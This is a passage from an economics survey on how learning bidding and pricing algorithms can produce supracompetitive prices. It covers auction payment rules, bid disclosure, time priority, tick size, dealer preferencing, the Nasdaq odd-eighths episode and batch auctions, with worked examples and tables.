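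The low bids persisted even when exploration continued. In a run of 100 million auctions with exploration fixed at 0.1%, the first-price bidders never settled, but spent most of the time moving between several low bids. Douglas and colleagues, however, found that programs exploring at a constant rate always end up competing. The most likely reason for the difference is that their programs average all past profits, so their estimates eventually stop moving, while the first-price bidders here give recent auctions a fixed weight, so older results keep losing influence.

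### Other explanations for the gap

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations, including that second-price auctions are easier to learn because one bid is best whatever the rival does. They simulated auctions in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids. Only the pure second-price rule has a bid that is always best, but the programs also reached the competitive level when the price was close to the second-highest bid. Low bids became gradually more common as the weight on the winner's own bid increased.

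Another possibility was that programs in first-price auctions rarely come across a profitable deviation. When both bid 0.35, any higher bid is profitable under the second-price rule, but only those up to 0.65 are under the first-price rule. Restricting exploration to the bids just above and below the current one removed this difference but barely changed the results.

Second-price bidders might also have been able to sustain low bids but had trouble finding them. Banchio and Skrzypacz started both programs at 0.40 and let them explore more. Second-price bidders moved to the competitive level, while first-price bidders kept bidding low.

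Finally, they added a pull towards low bids by having the programs occasionally choose the lowest bid whose estimate was close to the best. Bids then ended below the competitive level under both auction rules. This shows that a downward pull is enough to produce low bids. It is weaker evidence that outbidding by one tick creates that pull in ordinary first-price auctions, although the other tests leave few other explanations.

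The same account explains why the programs do not reach 0.05, the bid that would earn them the most together. Against a rival that still bids at random, 0.05 almost never wins, so a program's estimate of that bid's value drops early. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added several bids of zero or less, which amount to staying out of the auction, 0.05 won more often in the early rounds and the programs settled on it more often. A reserve price, the lowest bid the seller accepts, had a similar effect. With a reserve of 0.20, the programs still settled on low bids above the reserve.

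A third learning bidder made low bids rarer at a discount factor of 0.99, but they returned at 0.999. Banchio and Skrzypacz also added a bidder that chose at random between 0 and 1, which for the two programs resembles a client that sometimes declines every quote. Most first-price bids then rose to 0.60 or 0.65, although the most profitable common bid was 0.50. They conclude that the random bidder substantially reduced the gains from collusion. In their payoff formula, though, two programs earn 0.24 together when both bid 0.60, compared with 0.25 when both bid 0.50 and less than 0.05 when both bid 0.95. The seller got a higher price, but the bidders kept most of what a cartel could have earned.

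### Other starting values and other algorithms

Bichler and colleagues reproduced the low first-price bids and then changed the programs. In the original experiment, every estimate started at about 100, the value of winning every auction for free. When the estimates started at 0 and exploration stayed constant, the programs learned to bid competitively. With the high starting values and the same constant exploration, they kept returning to low bids. A discount factor of 0.25 also brought bids close to the competitive level. Giving the two programs different settings moved bids in the same direction, but less.

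The low bids are sensitive to inflated starting estimates, which Calvano and colleagues regard as a source of spurious collusion. Different firms' programs are also unlikely to use the same settings.

Bichler and colleagues also matched Q-learning with Exp3, an algorithm that assigns a probability to every bid and raises it for bids that have earned high payoffs. Two Exp3 programs quickly reached the competitive level. A Q-learning program facing Exp3 also reached it, but more slowly. Most other pairings of common bandit algorithms also ended in competition, and the exceptions paired Q-learning with particular bandits.

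Low revenue can also result from the bidders' goal rather than from collusion. Advertisers often hire firms to bid for them and judge these firms by return on investment, which is profit divided by spending. This makes cheap wins especially attractive. With two bidders, values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a reserve price of 0.05, Bichler and colleagues' formulas imply that a bidder with a value of 1 bids about 0.50 if it maximises profit and only 0.25 if it maximises return on investment. Both are equilibrium bids, reached without collusion or mistakes. Under the second-price rule, both kinds of bidder bid their value. A seller that switched to first-price auctions and saw its revenue fall could therefore mistake the effect of the bidders' goal for collusion.

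*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) reports six experiments that varied many settings at once. The first used Q-learning bidders that always valued the item at 1. In the next three, bidders received a new signal of the item's value in each auction. Some used Q-learning, and others used LinUCB or Thompson sampling, two bandit methods that do more to explore bids with uncertain payoffs. In the last two, bidders paced a budget, scaling their bids up or down to spend a fixed sum evenly over time, instead of learning the payoff of each bid.

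| Bidding programs | First-price revenue compared with second-price |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed value | 0.8% higher |
| Q-learning, changing values | 11% lower |
| LinUCB | 19% lower |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7% lower |
| Budget pacing, multiplicative rule | 9% higher |
| Budget pacing, feedback controller | 28.7% higher |

Rawat's experiment is the closest to that of Banchio and Skrzypacz, but it showed almost no difference in revenue between first-price and second-price auctions. For two patient bidders that update only the bid they made, the effects Rawat reports add up to first-price revenue about 0.02 lower, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz found a gap of 0.71. Exploration may explain much of this disagreement, because Rawat's programs start by bidding entirely at random and do so less and less over 90,000 auctions. That would also explain why starting estimates hardly mattered for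 Rawat but mattered so much for Bichler and colleagues.

In all the experiments with learning bidders, the number of bidders had a much larger effect than the payment rule. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21% with Q-learning and fixed values, and by 57% with LinUCB. Rawat did not examine how low bids arose or test language models as bidders. The rows on learning programs seem more relevant to dealers than those on budget pacing, since a dealer answering requests has no fixed sum to spend.

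Together, these tests suggest that the near-total collapse of first-price revenue is a special case. First-price auctions still earn less than second-price auctions with several learning methods, but not all, and the gap is smaller.

### Procurement with two prices

Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, simulated sellers directly. Firms compete for public contracts, and the lowest tender wins. Each firm can quote a fair price *b* or a higher collusive price α*b*. With two equal firms, each earns *b*/2 if both quote the fair price and α*b*/2 if both quote the high one. If their quotes differ, the firm quoting the fair price earns *b* and the other earns nothing. If α is between 1 and 2, each firm earns more by quoting the fair price whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both quoted the high price than if both quoted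 the fair one.

Two equal firms using the same learning method ended up with these outcomes, on average over training:

| Learning method | Both fair | Both high | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| Simple bandit with random exploration | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| MAPPO, a neural network that adjusts its strategy directly | 52% | 10% | 38% |
| D3QN, a neural-network version of Q-learning | 37% | 16% | 47% |
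| UCB, a bandit with a bonus for rarely tried prices | 40% | 58% | 2% |

Two firms that chose at random would both quote high 25% of the time. Most methods stayed well below that, and Sadoune and colleagues conclude that the lowest-price rule generally resists unplanned coordination. The simple bandits probably learned to compete better than the table suggests. Their listed exploration rate is 30%, so even two bandits that always preferred the fair price would both quote it only about 72% of the time. D3QN stayed close to random choice.

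With five equal firms, UCB programs all quoted high 43% of the time, but only 8% when the firms differed in strength. The other methods never exceeded 2% with five firms. UCB involves almost no randomness, and Douglas and colleagues found that identical programs without randomness end up at the high price.

This result is reassuring about crude collusion between different programs, but it does not test Banchio and Skrzypacz's explanation, because with only two prices a firm cannot undercut by one small step and then gradually raise its price again. The model also treats the whole winning tender as profit, ignoring costs, so the firms earn well even at the fair price.

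### Losing bidders that stop learning

The second-price rule did well with two bidders who had equal values, but it is less reliable when values differ. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) builds on a result by Kolumbus and Nisan about two bidders whose values stay the same from one auction to the next. Both bidders use no-regret algorithms, which over time earn almost as much as the best single bid would have earned.

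The bidder with the higher value soon learns to bid above its rival's value and wins every time. The rival then loses with any bid up to its own value, so it has no reason to bid that much. The winner pays the rival's bid, so the seller earns less than it would if the rival bid its full value.

Suppose one dealer has a cost of 6 and another a cost of 7, and the client pays the second-lowest quote. If both dealers quoted their cost, the client would pay 7. But once the first dealer quotes 6 every time, the second loses whether it quotes 7 or 9. If it stays at 9, the client pays 9, although neither program has colluded or made a mistake that reduces its own profit.

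In a truthful auction, bidding one's true value is always a best choice. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, under a common learning rule, the problem affects every truthful auction without randomness if the winner learns at least as fast as the loser. If the loser learns faster, many of these auctions, including the second-price auction, lead it to bid its value.

Aggarwal and colleagues propose adding a little randomness to the auction, so that a higher bid always brings a slightly better chance of winning. The weaker bidder then occasionally wins and learns that bidding its true value is profitable. They show that the random element can be very small. Such an auction can earn the seller more than a second-price auction with a reserve price, which is the best possible design for fully rational bidders.

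The seller can do better still by using randomness only at the start. If it keeps one rule for all *T* auctions, its shortfall compared with selling to rational bidders grows roughly as *T*^(3/4). Starting with a randomised auction and later switching to the ordinary second-price rule slows that growth to √*T*. Ignoring constants, the shortfall over a million auctions falls from about 32,000 to 1,000. A venue could apply the idea to quotes, but the client would sometimes have to trade with the more expensive dealer.

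### What bidders learn afterwards

Venues that take sealed bids differ in what they disclose afterwards. Some disclose only who won, and some publish every bid. A venue can also tell each bidder only the lowest bid that would have won. If the bids were 0.30 and 0.40, the loser would learn that it needed to bid about 0.40, and the winner would learn that about 0.30 would have been enough. On bond platforms, usually only the winner gets this information, as the cover price.

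When Google moved its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it also began sending every buyer the minimum winning bid. According to *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025), the feedback in such display auctions is a single number.

Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their first-price bidders the same information. After every auction, the programs used it to update their estimates for all 19 bids, which is the synchronous learning that Asker and colleagues studied. In 500 simulations, their bids were almost perfectly competitive.

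The new information stops the programs from drifting back to lower bids. Suppose both have moved from 0.30 to 0.35. Without disclosure, their estimates of what 0.30 earns stay high because they no longer use that bid. With disclosure, each program calculates after every auction that 0.30 would have earned nothing, 0.35 earns 0.325 on average and 0.40 would have earned 0.60. The estimate for 0.30 falls quickly, and the programs next move up to 0.40. They stop at 0.90, where bidding one tick higher earns no more than staying.

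Rawat's results raise some doubt about how general this is. In the experiment with fixed values, first-price bidders that updated every estimate brought the seller about 0.035 less per auction than bidders that updated only the estimate for the bid they had made. The effect is small but in the opposite direction. Rawat ranks settings by their effect without examining how the programs work internally, so the reason is unclear.

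### When disclosure helps a cartel

Economists have long worried that disclosing bids helps cartels. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler argued that a cartel's main difficulty is detecting members who secretly cut their prices. When an authority opens sealed tenders in public, with names and prices, no member can cut its price unnoticed.

Bidders can still collude when bids are hidden. Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn, in *Tacit collusion in repeated auctions* (2004), studied bidders who learn only who won each auction. Two such bidders can take turns winning while the other bids the minimum, and both return to competitive bids for good if the wrong bidder wins. Banchio and Skrzypacz calculate how patient two bidders must be for this to work. With the 19 possible bids in their model, the discount factor must be at least 0.63 under the first-price rule but only 0.03 under the second-price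 rule. Under the second-price rule, the designated winner can bid 0.95 while paying only 0.05, so a rival that tried to win out of turn would have to pay 0.95. A cartel that can remember who won can therefore collude more easily under the second-price rule, the reverse of what the results for programs without memory suggest.

Learning programs can also punish rivals without seeing their choices. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), Calvano and colleagues showed Q-learning sellers only the market price, which also moved with random changes in demand. The programs learned to respond to price drops, whether caused by a rival or by weak demand, with price wars that gradually faded. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) lists this among the studies that found supracompetitive prices beyond the original experiment. The result weakens the case for secrecy as a safeguard against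 collusion, at least where programs remember past prices and have enough time to learn.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising* (Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, 2024) gives the strongest evidence that information can help bidders at the seller's expense. The simulated auctions were for several advertising slots on a search page, with up to five advertisers that valued a click differently. The bidding programs all had memory, but some used Q-learning and others used a neural network that could calculate what other bids would have earned. When the programs had enough information, the seller earned less from the neural networks than from Q-learning, and better-informed starting estimates also lowered its revenue. Bids stayed too low even under a payment rule that makes it best for a rational advertiser to bid its true value.

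This is close to the opposite of what Banchio and Skrzypacz found, and memory is a plausible reason. They had warned that disclosure could backfire if bidders switched to programs that store recent bids. But the evidence on memory is mixed. In Rawat's experiment with fixed values, programs that remembered the last winning bid raised the seller's revenue by about 0.036 per auction. With changing values, similar extra information reduced revenue by about 0.10, a fifth of the average. The extra information also requires larger tables, which slow learning, so this loss need not come from punishment. The neural networks of Sadoune and colleagues rarely coordinated even though they were given how often each rival had quoted high, but averages over the whole history are a poor way to detect a recent price cut.

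Disclosure should help clients most when prices are high by mistake and sellers cannot easily identify or target a price cutter. An RFQ platform fits fairly well, because clients choose a new panel for each request and the platform could show losing dealers the winning quote without naming the winner. The cartel effect is more likely to dominate in public tenders, where the same few firms meet repeatedly and the authority publishes names and prices. With only two sellers, withholding the name does not hide the winner, because the loser knows who it was.

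A platform also cannot control how dealers' programs use the information. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs bid competitively only because they used the minimum winning bid to re-estimate the profit from every possible bid. The sellers that Calvano and colleagues simulated in 2020 saw their rivals' past prices but did not use them this way, and their prices stayed high. If dealers' programs work like those sellers, publishing the winning quote could let them punish price cuts without teaching them that price cuts are profitable.

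## Time priority and price steps

Telling a losing dealer which quote would have won lowers prices only if cutting to that quote is worthwhile, and often it earns no more than matching a rival. Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on which of several equal quotes the venue fills first and how small a price step it allows.

In the earlier example of two sellers with a cost of 6 and a tick of 1, a price of 8 can persist if they split the trade, because cutting to 7 earns no more than sharing. If time priority applies instead and seller A quoted 8 first, A earns 2 and seller B earns nothing, so B cuts to 7 and earns 1. A cannot gain by following, because it would stand behind B at 7 and make no profit at 6, so the price stays at 7.

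The same comparison works for any number of sellers. Let *n* sellers quote a price that is *m* above their cost, and let *t* be the tick. When they split the trade, each earns *m*/*n*, and one that undercuts by a tick earns *m* − *t*. Nobody gains by undercutting if

$$m \le \frac{n}{n-1}\,t.$$

Under time priority, a seller at the back of the queue earns nothing by matching, so it undercuts whenever *m* − *t* is above zero. The price is stable only if

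$$m \le t,$$

however many sellers there are.

With two sellers, time priority lowers the highest stable margin from two ticks to one. Without time priority, the limit is 1.5 ticks with three sellers and 1.1 with ten. If the cost is an allowed price, margins come in whole ticks, so time priority makes no difference with three or more sellers. It can still matter when the cost falls between two allowed prices. For example, three sellers with a cost of 6.6 can hold a price of 8 by sharing the trade, because each earns 0.47 and would earn only 0.40 by cutting to 7. Under time priority, the seller at the back of the queue would cut to 7 to earn the 0.40.

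In a single meeting, time priority lowers the price by at most one tick, which matters only when ticks are large. Han gives an extreme case in which dealers split ties and can quote a spread of only 0.1 or 0.8. If both quote 0.8, each earns 0.4. A dealer that cuts to 0.1 earns only 0.1, so both stay at 0.8. With time priority, the dealer that quoted second would earn nothing at 0.8, so it would cut to 0.1.

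### Undercutting one tick at a time

Most electronic exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010) explain in *Limit order books* that without a rule favoring earlier offers, a trader has no reason to show an offer earlier than necessary. A trader who does not want to wait behind others at the same price has to improve on that price by at least one tick, the smallest price step allowed, so the tick sets the cost of moving ahead.

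Cordella and Foucault studied how sellers get from a high price to the lowest stable one in *Minimum Price Variations, Time Priority and Quote Dynamics* (1999). Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, summarise the result as showing that dealers undercut each other tick by tick, that a larger tick brings them to the competitive price sooner, and that a tick of zero is never the best choice.

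In the running example, suppose the price starts at 10, the sellers lower it by one tick between clients, and they stop one tick above their cost of 6.

| Tick | Cuts until the price stops falling | Total paid above cost by the first 100 clients | Total paid above cost by the first 800 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 106 | 806 |
| 0.1 | 39 | 88 | 158 |
| 0.01 | 399 | 351 | 806 |

With a tick of 0.01, the price falls almost to cost, but only after 399 cuts. The first 800 clients pay exactly as much in total as they would with a tick of 1, and they would pay much less with a tick of 0.1. In a real market, news about the asset would keep restarting this process, so how long the price takes to fall matters as much as how far it falls.

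The example assumes that sellers never cut by more than one tick. A seller that expected a long series of cuts might cut straight to the lowest price, which would largely eliminate the cost of a small tick.

### What time priority leaves in place

When the price stops at 7, the seller at the front of the queue earns 1 on every trade and the other earns nothing. If they split the trades, each would earn 0.5 per trade. The client pays 7 in both cases. Time priority gives the last tick to the fastest seller, so sellers have a reason to spend money on speed. Batch auctions are one way to remove that incentive.

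Patient sellers can also still collude. When the two sellers split the trade, a price of 10 lasts if the discount factor δ is at least 1/3. Now suppose that each is first in the queue half the time and knows its place before it quotes. A seller that finds itself second earns nothing this round by staying at 10, against 3 for cutting to 9. It stays only if the future is worth enough:

$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 3, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge \frac{3}{5}.$$

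With *n* sellers and a very fine tick, the minimum discount factor that sustains collusion rises from 1 − 1/*n* to *n*/(*n* + 1). For two sellers it rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and for five from 0.80 to 0.83. Dealers who meet every few minutes have discount factors much closer to 1.

Time priority hurts a cartel more when one seller is always faster. The slower seller then earns nothing from the high price, so no threat can keep it from undercutting. To hold the price at 10, the faster seller would have to let the slower one win some trades, for example by quoting above 10 in every other round.

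Gould and colleagues describe another rule, pro-rata priority, which is common in futures markets. It divides an incoming order among the offers at the best price in proportion to their size. When sellers offer equal amounts, this is the same as splitting the trade, so the weaker condition with *n*/(*n* − 1) applies. A seller can also win a larger share by offering more units than it wants to sell, which does not change the price the client pays.

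Time priority also applies only within each venue. Degryse and Karagiannis (2019), in *Priority Rules*, note that US regulation requires brokers to respect the best price across exchanges but not the order in which offers arrived. If two exchanges show the same price, a broker can send its client's order to either, so a dealer that matches a price on one exchange may trade ahead of the dealer that set it on another. Matching then becomes profitable again. On some venues, including the Toronto Stock Exchange, an order goes first to an offer from the same broker, even if that offer arrived later.

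Degryse and Karagiannis compare this own-broker rule with time priority in a model where investors choose between waiting with an offer and trading at once. Investors do better under time priority when the tick is small relative to the differences in how much they value the asset, and better under the own-broker rule when it is large. Even when the tick is small, brokers left to choose adopt the own-broker rule, although their clients would all be better off if none of them did. The model contains no collusion, but it explains why a market might not adopt time priority on its own.

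### Orders that go to a preferred dealer

A broker can also weaken price competition through preferencing, which means promising its clients' orders in advance to one dealer, on condition that the dealer matches the best quote in the market. Dutta and Madhavan concluded in *Competition and Collusion in Dealer Markets* (1997) that dealers can keep spreads above the competitive level without cooperating explicitly. They found that arrangements that restrict access to orders, such as preferencing, make this easier because a better quote then attracts fewer orders. Their result requires neither a coarse tick nor clients who know more than dealers.

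In the running example, let a share φ of clients have a preferred seller, half of them with each, while the rest go to the best quote. If both sellers quote 10, each still earns 2. A seller that cuts to 9 wins all the free clients but only its own half of the others, so it earns

$$3\left(1-\frac{\varphi}{2}\right).$$

If φ is two thirds, this is exactly 2. When more than two thirds of clients have a preferred seller, a price of 10 is therefore stable even if the sellers meet only once and make no threats. With a smaller φ, the sellers need a threat to hold the price at 10, but client preferences still lower the δ required. If half the clients have a preferred seller, a cut earns 2.25 instead of 3, and the required δ drops from 1/3 to 1/9.

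For two sellers in general, no seller gains by undercutting if

$$m \le \frac{2-\varphi}{1-\varphi}\,t.$$

With 90% of clients committed, the highest stable margin is 11 ticks. The effect is much weaker with many sellers, because each has only a small group of clients of its own. With ten sellers and the same 90%, that margin is about two ticks.

According to Degryse and Karagiannis, the US Congress directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study preferencing on exchanges in 1996. The SEC found no proof of bad effects but did not rule them out.

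### The missing odd eighths on Nasdaq

In the early 1990s, US shares traded in steps of an eighth of a dollar, and on Nasdaq several dealers quoted prices for each share. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), Christie and Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 actively traded shares, dealers almost never quoted prices ending in 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8, so the gap between the best buying and selling prices was almost always at least 25 cents. Han recounts that this evidence was consistent with dealers colluding implicitly to keep the gap that wide.

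A 25-cent gap is not suspicious in itself. If a share is worth 20⅛, dealers who buy at 20 and sell at 20¼ earn one tick on each side, and a dealer that undercuts by a tick earns nothing. By the same logic, dealers should quote the odd eighths 20⅛ and 20⅜ when the share is worth 20¼. As share values move, odd eighths should appear about as often as even ones, so the tick size can explain the 25-cent gap but not the absence of odd eighths.

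Several explanations competed:

- The dealers were colluding. By avoiding odd eighths they in effect doubled the tick, and with it the margin that could last.
- Even eighths were a natural meeting point. Kandel and Marx (1997), in the summary by Cartea, Chang and Penalva, argued that a coarse price grid has several equilibria and that even eighths helped dealers settle on one they preferred.
- Undercutting brought in too few orders. Nasdaq brokers could send orders to a preferred dealer that matched the best quote, and there was no time priority between dealers, so a dealer that improved the price by an eighth gained little business from it.
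- Traders prefer round numbers, and prices cluster on them in many markets without any collusion.

Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994, and on 27 May several dealers began to use odd eighths. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found that spreads fell by almost half in some of the most heavily traded shares. This counts against brokers' habits and a liking for round numbers as explanations. Neither would change overnight because of a newspaper article, but dealers who feared an investigation would have had a reason to change at once.

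Two investigations then found that the dealers had been communicating with each other. In July 1996, the US Justice Department brought a civil antitrust case against 24 Nasdaq dealers and settled it the same day. Its complaint alleged that dealers shared a convention of quoting only in even eighths when their own spread was three quarters of a dollar or more. Traders pressured those who broke the convention, partly in telephone calls that investigators could hear on tape. The settlement required the firms to record and check a sample of their traders' calls. In August 1996, the SEC reported that dealers had also shared information about customers' orders, coordinated quotes and trades, and harassed or refused to deal with competitors who narrowed spreads.

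Nasdaq is therefore a poor example of collusion without communication, although it looked like a good one from the quotes alone. Christie and Schultz could show that competition was weak, but only the phone calls revealed that dealers enforced the convention by talking to each other. Preferencing may still have helped them maintain it, because a convention is easier to police when breaking it brings in few extra orders.

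The SEC's 1997 order handling rules required dealers to display a customer's order if it improved on their own quote, which let ordinary investors undercut the dealers. In December 1997, the brokerage firms agreed to pay about $900 million to end a lawsuit by investors, without admitting wrongdoing.

### Learning market makers in an order book

Cartea, Chang and Penalva examined whether learning programs could settle on a wide spread without a convention or phone calls. In their model, *n* market makers sell one unit to each arriving client, and each chooses a half-spread from a grid between 0 and 2. Their costs are zero. Slower competitors stand ready to sell at 2, so nobody can charge more. Market maker *i* wins the trade with probability

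$$P_i = \frac{e^{-\mu a_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\mu a_j}},$$

where $a_i$ is its half-spread. The tightest quote usually wins but not always, because quotes reach the exchange with random delays. A higher μ makes the best quote more certain to win. Market makers with equal quotes have equal chances, so the model has no time priority. Each program learns only its own profit.

If half-spreads could take any value, fully informed market makers that met once would quote *n*/(μ(*n* − 1)), as long as this is below 2. With a tick of *t*, every allowed half-spread *a* in the following range is an equilibrium:

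$$\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{t}{e^{\mu t}-1} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{t}{1-e^{-\mu t}}.$$

The range is always *n*/(*n* − 1) ticks wide, or two ticks for two market makers. When μ becomes very large and the best quote always wins, the range runs from 0 to *n*/(*n* − 1) ticks, which is the condition for sellers that split ties. A finer tick narrows the range around the competitive benchmark and so caps the excess profit.

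With two market makers and a tick of 1, the only sensible quotes are 1 and 2. Setting μ = 2 makes the benchmark exactly 1.

| | Rival quotes 1 | Rival quotes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A market maker quoting 1 earns | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| A market maker quoting 2 earns | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Both agents quoting 1 is an equilibrium, and so is both quoting 2. But if μ is below about 1.1, undercutting wins so few extra trades that both quoting 2 is the only equilibrium.

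Cartea, Chang and Penalva used mathematical analysis as well as simulations. When a program changes its estimates in very small steps, random variation averages out and its path follows a set of differential equations, whose end points they could analyse. For two market makers, they proved that four kinds of program always settle on one of the equilibria: Exp3, synchronous Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that makes larger updates for prices it rarely quotes, and Cross learning, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the profit it has just earned. This holds for the two kinds of Q-learning only if they explore little.

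The starting point determines which equilibrium Exp3 and Cross learning reach. With μ = 2, about 76% of starting points led to a quote of 1. With μ at about 1.4, only 27% did, and the rest led to a quote of 2.

They call it tacit collusion whenever programs settle above the lowest equilibrium, and they argue that the programs reward and punish one another because each gradually moves to the lower quote if its rival does. That stretches the term, since a program that lowers its quote because its own profits have fallen is adapting to its rival. The high price comes from the tick, and the equilibrium at 2 would hold without any such response. Quoting 2 is not a mistake either, since neither program could earn more by changing its quote alone.

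Basic Q-learning did worse for clients. It often settled on unequal quotes, with one program at 2 earning 0.24 and the other at 1 earning 0.88. The program at 2 could have earned 0.50 by moving to 1, but it had stopped trying other quotes. This is collusion by mistake, so the quotes need not fall within the range of equilibria.

They then computed where the programs end up for ten tick sizes between 1 and 0.1. For the programs that reach an equilibrium, the profit gain fell from 20–30% to about zero as the tick became finer. For basic Q-learning, it fell only from 30–40% to 20–30%. At small ticks the programs rarely reached the lowest equilibrium, but this made little difference because all the equilibria were close together.

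The finer grid also slowed learning. Programs that update their quotes every millisecond needed about 33 minutes to settle with a tick of 1, and about 8.5 trading days with a tick of 0.1. The programs took longer because they had more prices to compare, whereas the delay in Cordella and Foucault's model came from the number of small price cuts.

These results also make it risky to set the tick based on the observed spread. Suppose a regulator wants spreads to be two ticks wide and enlarges the tick to achieve this. The larger tick allows wider equilibria, so the programs may settle on a wider spread, and the regulator would then seem to need a still larger tick.

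### When a finer tick raises the price

Colliard and colleagues found that a finer tick can make dealer programs less competitive. They repeated their simulated requests for quotes with ticks of 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. The average spread widened as the tick fell from 1 to 0.1 and narrowed slightly at the two smaller ticks. Fully informed dealers would have quoted tighter spreads at every step.

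A finer tick makes undercutting more profitable. Against a rival that quotes 5, a dealer earns 0.59 per request by cutting to 4.9 but only 0.42 by cutting to 4. But a finer tick also spreads the same amount of exploration over more prices, so the programs try each price fewer times and are more likely to miss that undercutting is profitable. They try each price at random about 960 times with a tick of 1, 90 times with a tick of 0.1 and 9 times with a tick of 0.01.

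To separate the effects, Colliard and colleagues let programs with finer grids explore for longer, so that every price got about 90 trials regardless of tick size. Spreads then narrowed steadily as the tick fell. A dealer that reduces its tick could therefore end up with a higher price, but also lengthening its program's exploration should prevent this.

The slight narrowing below 0.1 does not fit this account very well, because 9 trials per price should be worse than 90. It may occur because a tick of 0.01 puts ten prices where a tick of 0.1 had one, and a program that happens to settle on any of them breaks the tie.

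Cartea, Chang and Penalva reached a more favourable conclusion about small ticks than Colliard and colleagues, mainly because they studied where programs end up given unlimited time. Colliard and colleagues gave every program the same limited exploration and measured the price after a million requests. Both studies found that a finer grid slows learning. In the first study, learning took 8.5 trading days on the finer grid instead of 33 minutes. In the second, programs stopped exploring before they finished learning. Limited exploration is more realistic for a dealer that sees one request every few minutes.

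Studies of real exchanges also give mixed results, and they examined ordinary trading without testing whether learning programs were colluding. For liquid shares, a smaller tick narrows the spread but reduces the number of units on offer, and for illiquid shares it worsens market quality, according to *Tick Size, Trading Strategies, and Market Quality*, which tested these predictions on tick reductions in Japan and the United States. *Tick Size, Competition for Liquidity Provision, and Price Discovery* concludes that a smaller tick was on balance beneficial in the very liquid market for US government bonds. *When bigger is better*, by Dyhrberg, Foley and Svec, studied a cryptocurrency market whose tick was so small that traders could jump the queue at almost no cost. Raising the tick there reduced undercutting and increased the amounts on offer.

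The cryptocurrency case shows a limit to time priority. If a rival can move ahead by improving the price by a negligible amount, an early place in the queue gives no advantage, and traders have less reason to post offers. Clients save almost nothing from this undercutting. Time priority needs a tick large enough to protect a trader's place in the queue, but collusion is easier to contain when the tick is small.

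### No test of time priority among learning sellers

Time priority looks useful in the running example, but experiments have so far avoided it. Colliard and colleagues split ties, as did Han, and Cartea, Chang and Penalva gave equal quotes an equal chance of winning. No experiment with learning sellers seems to have changed only the time priority rule.

*Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests whether market makers trained with neural networks widen their spreads when a competitor becomes better informed. In most of the tests, a worse quote sometimes won the trade. Oberle and colleagues then retrained three market makers under what they call price-time priority, where each order goes to the tightest quote first and then to the next tightest. Spreads again did not widen. But the rule breaks ties at random, which gives each market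 maker the same average profit as splitting the trade, so the test doesn't show how time priority would affect spreads. It also doesn't show whether the spreads were supracompetitive, because the paper compares them only with one another and not with a competitive benchmark.

The profits in the simulation by Colliard and colleagues allow a rough guess at how time priority would affect undercutting. Suppose one dealer is always slower and both quote 5. The slower dealer earns nothing by matching, so cutting to 4.9 raises its profit by 0.59, instead of the 0.29 it would gain if ties were split. It would need about a quarter as many trials to notice the gain, and about a thirteenth as many if both quoted 3, where undercutting was hardest to learn. The faster dealer would then earn nothing at 5 and would soon learn to match the lower quote, which would leave the slower one with nothing again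 and lead it to cut further.

This works only if the order of arrival is predictable. If each dealer is first half the time and its program does not know when, matching earns the whole profit in half the cases and nothing in the others. The average is the same 0.30 as before, so undercutting looks no more attractive. On a bond platform with sealed quotes, a dealer cannot see whether it is about to tie with a rival or whether it will be first. Time priority is more likely to help in an open order book, where a program can see the queue and take its own place into account before it quotes.

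## Batch auctions

Batch auctions usually drop time priority and treat all orders that arrive within an interval as simultaneous.

### How a batch clears

Suppose three sellers and three buyers place orders in the same interval. The sellers offer 2 units at 6 or more, 3 units at 7 or more, and 2 units at 9 or more. The buyers want 3 units at up to 10, 2 units at up to 8, and 2 units at up to 6. When the interval ends, the venue adds up the orders at each price.

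| Price | Units buyers want | Units sellers offer | Units that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Any price from 7 to 8 lets five units trade, so the venue needs a rule for choosing one. If it takes the midpoint, all five units trade at 7.50, even for the seller that asked for 6 and the buyer who would have paid 10. Electricity auctions often pay every seller the highest accepted offer instead, which here is 7.

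In a uniform-price auction, a seller's quote often affects only whether the seller trades, whereas a dealer's quote on a bond platform also affects the price the dealer receives.

### The race to hit old quotes

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with uniform-price auctions held, for example, every tenth of a second. They wanted to address a race for speed rather than collusion.

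*Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) illustrates the race with *N* equally fast trading firms, one of which quotes prices for an asset worth 0. Public news then raises the value to 1. The quoting firm tries to withdraw its old offer while the other *N* − 1 firms try to accept it. A continuous exchange processes messages one at a time, so one of the other firms buys before the offer is withdrawn with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, or 90% with ten firms.

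The quoting firm has to recover this loss from investors. Suppose investors trade at a rate $\lambda_I$ and pay the half-spread *s*, and news arrives at a rate $\lambda_J$. Any firm can choose to quote or to chase old quotes, so the two roles must earn the same:

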